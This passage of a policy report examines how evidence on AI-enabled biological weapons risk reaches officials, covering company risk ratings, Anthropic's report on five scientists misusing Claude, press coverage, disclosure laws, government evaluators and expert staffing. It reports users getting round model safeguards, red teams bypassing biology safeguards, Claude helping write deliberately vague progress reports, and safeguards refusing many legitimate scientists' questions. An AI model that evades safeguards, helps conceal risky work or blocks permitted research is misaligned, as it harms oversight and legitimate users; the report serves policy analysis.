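Anthropic also distinguishes between different kinds of help. One of its risk reports treats the production of known chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat model, with separate sections on what models can do and how the company limits them. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its tests had clearly shown Opus 4 to be well below the level at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company had still added stronger protections in 2025, mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance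 about sophisticated users of its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions, including many that legitimate scientists ask.

An official who receives a rating needs to know whom the model might help and whether the weapon is known or new. The official should also ask whether the company measured an effect or only failed to rule one out. News stories usually leave out these details.

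### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders can examine the system cards that AI companies publish. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers a model for life-sciences research. It has separate sections on who may use the model and on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and protein function prediction. NTI considered the system card for ChatGPT agent detailed and gave OpenAI credit for extensive red-teaming by outsiders.

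Other researchers can repeat some of these tests on a released model, although its safeguards may block the questions. They can't reproduce scores from a version without safeguards, read the private test questions, or see how OpenAI's advisers weighed the results to arrive at a rating. They can confirm that a company applied a rating, and often that the model does well on public biology tests, but they have to take the company's word that the rating is right.

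Claims about safeguards are particularly hard to check. OpenAI reasonably withholds details that could help people get round its protections, but an official deciding whether the government needs to intervene mostly wants to know whether those protections work. The best available evidence comes from outside testers who have seen the withheld details, including government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI.

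### Private briefings and the Rosalind programme

OpenAI followed the High rating with a biodefence summit in July 2025 for selected government researchers and nonprofits. OpenAI said beforehand that participants would discuss the risks of misuse and how its models could speed up research, and that it hoped to deepen its partnerships with the US and allied governments. According to NTI, participants explored how the models could be used for biodefence and gave some attention to reducing the risks.

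OpenAI's 2026 briefings also combined a warning with an offer. In April the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. On 29 May it opened the model to selected US government and allied partners and launched Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted developers to use the model for work such as detecting outbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the first users included a company that screens DNA orders, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

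*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it briefed the White House and several federal agencies. The company said this "on background", meaning that the statement is not attributed to a named person. The Miami Herald reports that the briefings came before the launch, and quotes Axios, which broke the story, on AI's "massive implications for biosecurity, including the creation of biological weapons".

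No public record shows what officials heard, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI spent more time on the danger or on the product. An agency does benefit from the arrangement, because scientists who use a model for months will learn more about its abilities than they could from slides. But an agency that comes to depend on a company's model may become less willing to restrict it.

After the staff cuts at the White House, the officials OpenAI was addressing there had too few specialists who could question a company's claims. A former White House expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officials had "kneecapped themselves" in their ability to make lasting policy.

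In its June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promised to share high-level findings where doing so would not create information hazards. It also promised continued access for government AI institutes and trusted biosecurity groups that evaluate its models. OpenAI would judge which findings are too hazardous to publish, but outside evaluators could form their own view of what it withholds.

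Companies can also brief Congress in secret. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies gave separate classified briefings to a House committee's staff in April 2026. The briefings dealt with computer security, but a company could present a biological finding in the same way. With separate sessions, staff can compare the companies' answers, and neither company has to reveal anything to its competitor.

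### Five cases of scientists using Claude

AI companies can report attempted misuse as well as test results that show what a model could help someone do. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on attempts to misuse its platform, covering biology, hacking, surveillance and fraud. The biology section describes five cases. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

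| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful; planned at a military institute | Safeguards blocked help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Older, weaker models gave mainly clerical help with data and study design |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, suppress immune defences | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour |
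| Cataloguing and redesigning venom toxins, with medicines as the stated aim | Helped with little interference from safeguards |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with little interference, and co-wrote progress reports that the researcher wanted kept vague |

Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists. It did not claim to have found a weapons programme, and wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm". All five projects could have had medical or defensive uses. The company was worried by the combination of risky research, links to state institutions and efforts to conceal who was using Claude, which it does not offer in the countries concerned. It concluded that the cases showed scientists associated with "state actors of concern" routinely getting round its controls to do research that could also serve harmful ends, but were not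 evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, because identifying them could expose them to harm. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, although it named two viruses and the family of a third. Without these details, outsiders cannot check the central inference, that the work had links to worrying state institutions. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, reports that two former officials reviewed the account before publication: Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, and Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Their review lends the account some credibility, but reading a draft is a much weaker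 check than examining the conversations behind it.

The company also gave officials a rough idea of how common such work is. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. The five cases were chosen as illustrations from a larger body of activity, so they can't show how often misuse occurs.

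These reports are also weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher gained little, but nobody knows what that researcher would have achieved without Claude. Drafting the grant application took an hour, which shows how fast the model writes but is not evidence of progress in a laboratory.

Anthropic says it told government authorities, which it does not name, and other affected AI companies about the chikungunya case. For the other four biology cases, it describes banning accounts and improving safeguards. It also says, in a general statement covering everything in the 154 pages, that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". A reader can't tell whether any official responsible for biosecurity knew about those four cases before the public did.

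### How the press reported them

The headlines differed mainly in how certain they sounded. CNN's story, by McPhillips, was *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, and CBS News' was *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. The Associated Press, in a story on radio station WDBO's website, wrote of research "that could have led to biological weapons". All three kept the uncertainty, although CNN's word "attempts" suggests more about the scientists' aims than Anthropic knew.

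Some news outlets left out the uncertainty about the researchers' intent. Engadget's headline was *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* opened with the statement that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was more careful about intent, but its full headline also mentioned cases linked to Iran, which a hurried reader could connect with the biology. The Iranian cases that Anthropic described involved surveillance, malware and the tracking of American naval forces.

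Even a careful article can quote someone who makes a stronger claim than the article itself does. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. In the same article, Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber may have had good reasons for this description from his time in government, but the published evidence doesn't support it.

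These differences could change what an official does. An official who thinks Anthropic caught weapons developers might call the FBI or an intelligence agency, while one who has read the company's conclusion would be more likely to ask how AI companies verify their users. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quoted that conclusion at length in only one paragraph.

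### What the law requires

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department, and it set a lower size threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main reporting requirements now come from states and the European Union.

| Rule | What the developer sends | Who receives it | When |
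|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report of a critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Report of a safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred |
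| EU code of practice | Report on a model's risks and safeguards | European Commission's AI Office | By the time of release, with limited exceptions |
| EU code of practice | First report of a serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In California, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, which *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, presents as setting the state apart. Unlike an incident report, an audit could give officials a check on the company's own account. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the makers of the most advanced models must meet the AI Act's underlying duties whether or not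 they sign.

These rules would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of its five cases as incidents. California's definition covers harm that results from a catastrophic risk, as well as some cases of model theft or loss of control. The EU's definition also depends mainly on harm that has occurred. When a company closes a scientist's account over a worrying request to a chatbot, no such harm has occurred. Officials would therefore learn of a successful attack through the law, but could learn of an earlier attempt only if the company volunteered it.

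Disclosure rules cover test results better, though the results do not always reach officials directly. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, but it can remove material to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. It must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. The quarterly summaries it sends to the state cover only its own use of its models. The EU code is more useful to a government scientist because the AI Office receives the full report on the model, including results the developer would not publish.

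### Voluntary scrutiny in Washington

In June 2026, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring thinks the order was a reaction to the models' hacking abilities. Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes this to one person familiar with the request, and describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

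The request shows that officials can try to influence a release without a law, if they learn about the model in time. Since OSTP also deals with biological research, a company could use the same channel to report a biological finding. But under a voluntary system, the company can decline to submit the model or to follow the advice.

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits them to four things:

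- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

The accord could improve a company's own evidence, because an auditor may notice problems that employees have missed or played down. However, the reports go to the company's board, and Crowell & Moring describes no duty to send them to the government. The auditor also checks whether the controls work properly, a narrower question than whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The signatories said only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

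Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review models itself instead of relying on voluntary consultation. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national-security risks. A required review would also give officials comparable evidence from every developer, whereas they now hear most from the companies that choose to talk.

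### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Companies that warn about biological risks often recommend remedies that suit them. OpenAI's plan for biodefence relies heavily on giving trusted institutions access to its models. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with identity checks and stored records of use. A company that runs its own service can meet these conditions, but a developer that lets anyone download its model can't, so a rule based on Anthropic's conclusion would put some of Anthropic's competitors at a disadvantage.

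Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. If OpenAI did as the White House asked with GPT-5.6, it gave up customers, at least for a time. Anthropic met considerable political resistance over its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and then OpenAI released a rival to Mythos for cybersecurity work with much less resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) asked what had triggered the administration's concerns about Anthropic. Officials may have reacted more to the warnings than to the models' abilities, in which case Anthropic met more resistance because it said more. Other disagreements between Anthropic and the administration might explain the difference just as well. The episode concerned hacking, so it is only indirect evidence about biology.

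Strict safeguards can also drive users away. In the chikungunya case, the people running the service that scientists used to reach Claude knew their customers disliked blocked requests and turned to more permissive models. Anthropic did not want those customers, but legitimate biologists who meet the same refusals can also switch to other models. Joint action by companies carries legal risk too. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

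The objection about motives is therefore a reason to check a company's claims rather than dismiss them. Admissions that don't help a company sell its product deserve more trust than claims that flatter it. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had largely let the two toxin projects proceed, and that the operators it banned in the chikungunya case were back within days. Its claim that its safeguards are strong enough to force users onto weaker models is more flattering, and nobody outside the company can easily test it.

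Officials can also accept a finding without accepting the remedy proposed with it. Evidence that scientists are hiding their identities to use American models might justify checks on users, but it might equally justify better intelligence-sharing or no new rule. Officials could also ask a competitor whether it has seen the same activity. Anthropic told other companies about the chikungunya case, so at least one should be able to answer.

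### Outside evaluators and employees

Independent evaluators could settle many of these doubts, but they usually depend on the company for access, and the company can attach conditions. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. Companies have a legitimate reason to remove trade secrets or hazardous details, but a right of approval could also let them soften an unwelcome conclusion. Readers wouldn't know a company had that right unless the evaluator disclosed it, as METR did. An official reading an outside evaluation should ask who could change it before publication and who paid for it.

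In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service discourage good-faith testing, because researchers without a contract risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked companies to promise not to punish such work. The risk is especially high in biology, where red-teamers have to ask much the same questions as attackers and stricter safeguards make account closures more likely.

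Employees may know about problems that never appear in a system card. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal.

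California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously and must update them every month on the company's response. In Europe, the AI Office has had a confidential reporting tool since November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

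The California provisions cover only a developer's own employees whose job is to deal with these risks. A biologist in another department who noticed something alarming would have to rely on more general laws, as would the staff of an outside contractor such as Gryphon, whose specialists did some of the earliest biological testing of Claude.

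## Experts inside and near government

Technical results usually reach government in documents that specialists write for each other. Suppose an official hears about both OpenAI's "High" rating in biology and the laboratory trial that found no significant benefit for novices. A biologist on the official's staff could explain why the two do not conflict and suggest a step that makes sense either way, such as funding a larger trial. Without that help, the official has to choose between the two results or ask OpenAI what they mean.

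Governments draw on experts by commissioning reports from outside committees, running institutes that test AI models, hiring scientists as policy staff, and borrowing specialists from universities and think tanks.

### The National Academies' report

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government. A federal agency or Congress usually requests and pays for a study, and agrees with the Academies on a written statement of task that defines what the study will cover. The Academies then recruit unpaid experts for a committee and publish their names so that anyone can object to a bias or conflict of interest.

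The committee hears evidence partly in public and writes its conclusions in private. Anonymous outside reviewers criticise the draft, and the committee has to respond to their comments. The agency that paid for the study can't edit the result. This process makes a report hard to dismiss as one group's opinion, but it takes a long time.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* came out in March 2025, about 16 months after a presidential order requested it. President Trump had already revoked the order by then. The Defense Department paid for the study. The committee concentrated on biological design tools and concluded that they could design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but that no existing tool could design an entirely new virus. One reason was that a model can learn to predict how a virus will behave only from measurements of many related viruses, and few such measurements exist. Someone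 would also have to make and test any design in a laboratory, and the tools did little to make that easier.

The committee advised agencies to watch for specific developments, such as a large new dataset, and to reassess the risk when one occurred. That advice proved useful by December 2025, when Pannu told Congress about working viral genomes that scientists had written with AI. Those viruses infect bacteria, and the scientists used a well-studied virus as a template, so the work does not refute the committee's conclusion. But an official who quoted that conclusion without its date or details could have misled people within a year.

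### The biotechnology commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology through the defence authorisation act for 2022. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chaired it. The other commissioners included three serving members of Congress, former officials, scientists and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

The commissioners' main warning in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, published in April 2025, was that China was close to overtaking the United States. They recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years in response and create a White House office to coordinate biotechnology policy. They discussed misuse but treated AI mainly as a way to do biology faster.

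The commissioners wanted the government to build a national resource of high-quality biological data, partly so that AI developers could train better models. The Academies' committee also saw great benefits in better data, but had identified a lack of data as one of the limits on dangerous biological design. An official who read only the commission's report might fund the resource without asking whether any of the data needed restrictions. If OSTP set rules for access to the most dangerous data, as Pannu requested, the government could build the resource and still restrict that data.

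The commission had an advantage over scientific committees because some of its members could introduce bills. Within days of publishing the report, Young and several colleagues introduced one to create the coordination office, and Congress put some of the commission's other proposals into the defence act it passed that December. But the report had to be one that politicians from both parties could sign, and it did not go through the anonymous review that the Academies require.

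### Why other reports sound more alarming

In 2025 RAND published Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. The paper is about chatbots, so it does not contradict the Academies, even though its title seems to. Brent and McKelvey argued that developers' safety tests underestimated the danger, partly because developers assumed that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop most people.

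Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, offers a way to sort out such disagreements. In a podcast from RAND (2026), she distinguished three dangers:

- AI could help people overcome the technical or practical barriers to getting a biological weapon.
- AI could help them get past controls on dangerous materials.
- AI could help them design something that does not exist in nature.

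Brent and McKelvey dealt with the first, Microsoft's study of DNA screening with the second, and the Academies' committee largely with the third, so their conclusions could all be right.

Reports also differ in the size of the event they cover. Guerra's study covered only catastrophes at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, or about 70 million deaths based on her figure for confirmed COVID-19 deaths. Her team proposed nine layers of defence because any single one might fail. Officials planning for a disaster of that size would reasonably accept burdens that they would reject for a small attack with a toxin, even if they agreed with the Academies about what AI can currently do.

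### What government evaluators can test

Commissioned reports mostly review existing evidence. CAISI and UK AISI can produce new evidence, and developers give them access that few outsiders get. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, test new models before and after release.

In September 2025, OpenAI described the access it had given UK AISI, which included versions of its models without safeguards, unpublished details of how the protections worked, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for biological misuse. UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its protections as a result. A researcher using the public version of ChatGPT might have found some of the same weaknesses, but would have had more trouble working out what caused them.

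Government evaluators can also consult people with security clearances. A university virologist can judge whether a model's answer is scientifically sound, but someone who has read classified records of past weapons programmes may know whether it would solve a problem that held a programme back. In November 2024, the Commerce Department set up a taskforce for this kind of work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and NIH.

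Neither institute can test everything. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that the leading companies already run large and costly sets of biological tests, and advises CAISI to be more selective by first deciding which outcomes would be worst, then identifying the abilities that could lead to them, and only then writing its tests. This is sensible for a small institute, though it could miss a danger that nobody anticipated.

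The public sees only part of what the evaluators learn. In their first joint report, on an Anthropic model in November 2024, the American and British institutes published biology results from a public benchmark, which outsiders could also have run on the released model. Developers sometimes add a few lines about government testing to their system cards. The institutes have good reasons to withhold the full results, which may contain hazardous details and company secrets. But officials in other departments may know little more than the public unless they ask the institute directly.

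### How UK AISI's results reach ministers

UK AISI has about 100 employees, including weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team tells a company what it finds, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. In a recent test of ChatGPT, the team needed about six hours to get past safeguards against hacking advice.

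UK AISI is part of the science and technology department, so its staff can also send results to ministers through the civil service without requesting a meeting. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and directed it towards threats such as chemical and biological weapons. The UK government (2025) called this a "reset" and linked it to strengthening national security. The change probably helped findings on biology reach policymakers, because they now concerned the institute's main purpose.

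In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI reported that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure. This test of written plans is closer to Zhang and colleagues' computer study than to the trial in which novices did the laboratory work. The institute also found that safeguards were improving. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. UK AISI did not name either model, which protects its relationship with developers but prevents anyone else from checking the comparison.

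The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, promises a second trends report that "will help inform policy development" on AI and biology. It also promises to consider legislation to reduce the risks from AI-enabled biology "as soon as parliamentary time allows". That phrase sets no date, and the government that wrote it has since left office. Still, a researcher in Britain can point to a particular evaluation and a decision it is supposed to inform.

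The same document describes efforts to improve officials' own knowledge. A panel of outside experts under the science minister, Lord Vallance, helps officials anticipate new technologies. A project run through NATO will train non-specialist military and policy staff. The UK government has also presented papers on AI risks to the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on dangerous materials, so British analysis can also reach officials abroad.

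### MI5's warning and its new centre

On 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, spoke about AI and biological weapons in his annual speech on threats to Britain. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him describing the threat as "not yet realised – but the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight". Afterwards he warned that people with little skill might gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards failed, and that AI might generate pathogens never seen before.

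McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he did not claim to have caught any using it for biology. His warning carries weight because MI5 investigates people who want to kill, whereas almost all the other evidence concerns what models or volunteers can do. But he gave the public no way to tell whether his concern about biology came from secret intelligence or from tests like UK AISI's. According to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026), he said the intelligence agencies were working closely with the institute, so he and the institute may be relying on some of the same evidence.

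He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. It will combine secret and public information in assessments that he said would "separate the bluster from the realities" (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*). The centre draws on staff and knowledge from UK AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and threats from foreign states.

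McCallum said the government, not the centre, would decide how to respond. The centre is meant partly to prevent the confusion that arises when departments give ministers different assessments. These details come from the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, which summarised a Politico report in *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

A single assessment will save ministers from settling technical disputes between departments, but it could also hide disagreement among experts. For example, biologists still disagree about how much practical skill a novice needs, and a minister who reads one agreed paragraph may never learn of that disagreement. The centre could avoid this by stating how confident it is and recording where its contributors differ.

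### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Later in October, John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million will pay for a new laboratory and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the announcement included another £120 million for UK AISI.

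The lab's name could mislead a researcher who wants to report a dangerous model. Its two initial tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to what appears to be the government's own description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A finding about what a novice can learn from a chatbot still belongs with UK AISI, but the lab might be the right place to report a pathogen that current surveillance would miss.

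The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and it will work with the government's health, animal health and defence laboratories. OpenAI has promised it £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and support. On paper, the companies are contributing up to twice as much as the government, but they set the price of their own models, so the credits probably cost them much less. Scientists at the lab will get early experience of the best models, but they will depend on two companies whose products government bodies have to judge. Keeping the lab separate from UK AISI reduces this conflict of interest.

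People also move between these organisations. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI. Reid notes that Clifford now leads Anthropic's international affairs.

### The White House team

The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that the White House had lost most of its biosecurity specialists. A team of as many as 30 people had coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials on the science. Three former officials said the team shrank after Trump returned to office, until at times nobody worked solely on biosecurity.

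According to the former officials, the White House then relied on a small, changing group:

- a junior fellow without a security clearance
- a part-timer from RAND
- two CIA employees with little expertise in biosecurity
- an Air Force doctor who had been a consultant to the White House medical office.

Each of them could do part of the job, but the fellow could not have read a classified assessment, the CIA employees would have struggled to judge a biological claim, and the RAND specialist was there only some of the time. Outside the White House, reorganisations also broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats, so officials had fewer colleagues elsewhere to ask.

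A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to addressing the risks was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been developing policy for more than a year. The official called the Biden administration's screening policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of people who had worked on it. The official did not answer questions about staffing.

The reply is fair in that a large team does not guarantee a good policy. The former officials also spoke anonymously, and some may want to defend their own work. But the White House did not dispute their numbers. Its replacement for the screening policy was due by August 2025 and had not appeared when the Post published its account a year later. A lack of specialists may have contributed to the delay, though nobody has shown that it did.

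Other parts of government still have experts. At the Pentagon, a former leader of the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine programme is helping to develop defences with AI. He knows a great deal about antibodies, but developing vaccines is different from advising a president on whether a company's warning is sound. Paul Friedrichs, who led the White House pandemic office under Biden, told the Post that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared.

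When specialists leave, the government also loses what they had learned. A scientist who worked for both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration said that every change of president disrupts continuity, and that the latest was especially disruptive for biosecurity. New officials may need the basics explained before they can understand a new result, and OpenAI was among those ready to explain them.

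### The interagency group

The administration has since announced a group that could fill part of the gap. Under its July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research, OSTP "will convene an interagency group to monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including research done entirely on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an alternative to banning federal funding for biological research that uses AI.

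The group gives OSTP a reason to collect findings about design tools, which the rest of the policy mostly doesn't cover. For instance, the group could follow the Academies' advice to watch for new datasets and ask for a new assessment when one appears. But the announcement assigns it only monitoring and gives it no power to restrict anything. The group will also need people who understand the research, and its member agencies would have to supply them from teams that have shrunk.

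It is also one of several new bodies. In August, Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Trump added the Super Intelligence Force in October. A researcher with a finding about a design tool could reasonably write to all three, and each might assume another was handling it.

### Fellowships and secondments

Congress has its own shortage of scientists. In 1995, it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced detailed technical reports for legislators. Other congressional agencies have since taken over some of that work, but members' offices still depend heavily on fellows paid by other organizations.

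The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run the best-known fellowship programme since 1973. It places scientists in congressional offices and federal agencies, usually for a year or two. Scientific societies pay for many of the congressional fellows. Newer programmes, including one run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, specialise in technology. Horizon places people who work on AI and biosecurity. A fellow with a doctorate in biology can read a system card on the day a company publishes it and tell the office whether it affects a bill. The office often loses that knowledge when the fellowship ends.

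Under a 1970 law, federal agencies can also borrow employees from universities, state governments and eligible nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension. The lending institution can keep paying some or all of the person's salary.

Guerra's career shows how people carry knowledge between these places. She trained as a cancer biologist and moved into policy shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. She later worked at OSTP and then at NIST, where she built up the government's ability to test AI models for national-security risks. She now works at RAND. She knows what a White House office needs from a technical report because she has worked in one, and her move took that experience from NIST to RAND.

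### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had long been concerned about catastrophes from AI and engineered pandemics.

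Critics told Politico that the fellows were helping to draw Congress's attention to distant or speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that rules designed to prevent catastrophes would favour the largest AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon rejected the charge, describing Horizon as an independent organisation that did not pursue a policy agenda through its fellows. Horizon says its fellows take direction from the offices that host them. Those offices can ignore a fellow's advice, and they accept fellows because they need the help.

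Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It is much harder to show that a fellow changed a bill, or that a different fellow would have given different advice. But the replies do not fully answer the critics. A funder can influence policy without telling anyone what to think if it pays for positions that mostly attract people who already share its concerns. An office that gets a specialist in engineered pandemics at no cost and has nobody who studies discrimination will probably spend more time on pandemics.

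In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended its independence and its practice of giving analysis to government. Helping to draft the order is better evidence of influence than a fellow's presence in an office, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy shaped RAND's advice.

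The same foundation has supported many of the organisations whose work on this subject officials read, including SecureBio, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and NTI's biological programme. An official who hears the same priority from all of them should therefore also ask someone with a different funder. The shared funding does not make their findings wrong, and the organisations sometimes disagree with one another.

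Concern about biological attacks now extends well beyond this network. The Trump administration, which did not want to adopt the network's agenda, warned in its July 2025 AI plan that AI could help people make harmful pathogens, and MI5 has given the danger similar prominence. Their concern does not show whether Congress paid too much attention to the subject in 2023, when there was less evidence about what chatbots could do.

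Replacing the philanthropists with companies would not solve the problem. Politico also reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were paying for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Offices could publish who pays each fellow and what the fellow works on, which would at least let outsiders check whether the two are related. Congress could also pay for more of its own scientists. They would still have their own opinions, but they could stay long enough to compare new findings with earlier ones.

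## Framing a finding for a decision

A congressional staffer may summarize a study in one paragraph of a memo and have to leave most of it out. Researchers can influence what the staffer includes by choosing whom to describe as the attacker, which public interest to connect with the finding, whether to discuss present or future models, how to state the uncertainty, and what to ask for. Two honest summaries of the same result can therefore lead an official towards different decisions.

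### Who the attacker is

In its report on the June 2025 roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes between diffusion, in which chatbots spread knowledge to people who lack it, and amplification, in which design tools increase what trained scientists can do. It advises policymakers against using a single approach for both.

The kind of attacker a researcher describes suggests a remedy to officials. If the attacker is a novice, an official will probably think of chatbots that refuse dangerous requests and DNA sellers that check their customers. If the attacker is a trained scientist, the official would think of identity checks and restricted access to design tools. A hostile state can make its own DNA and train its own models, so the official would think of intelligence, export controls and vaccines instead.

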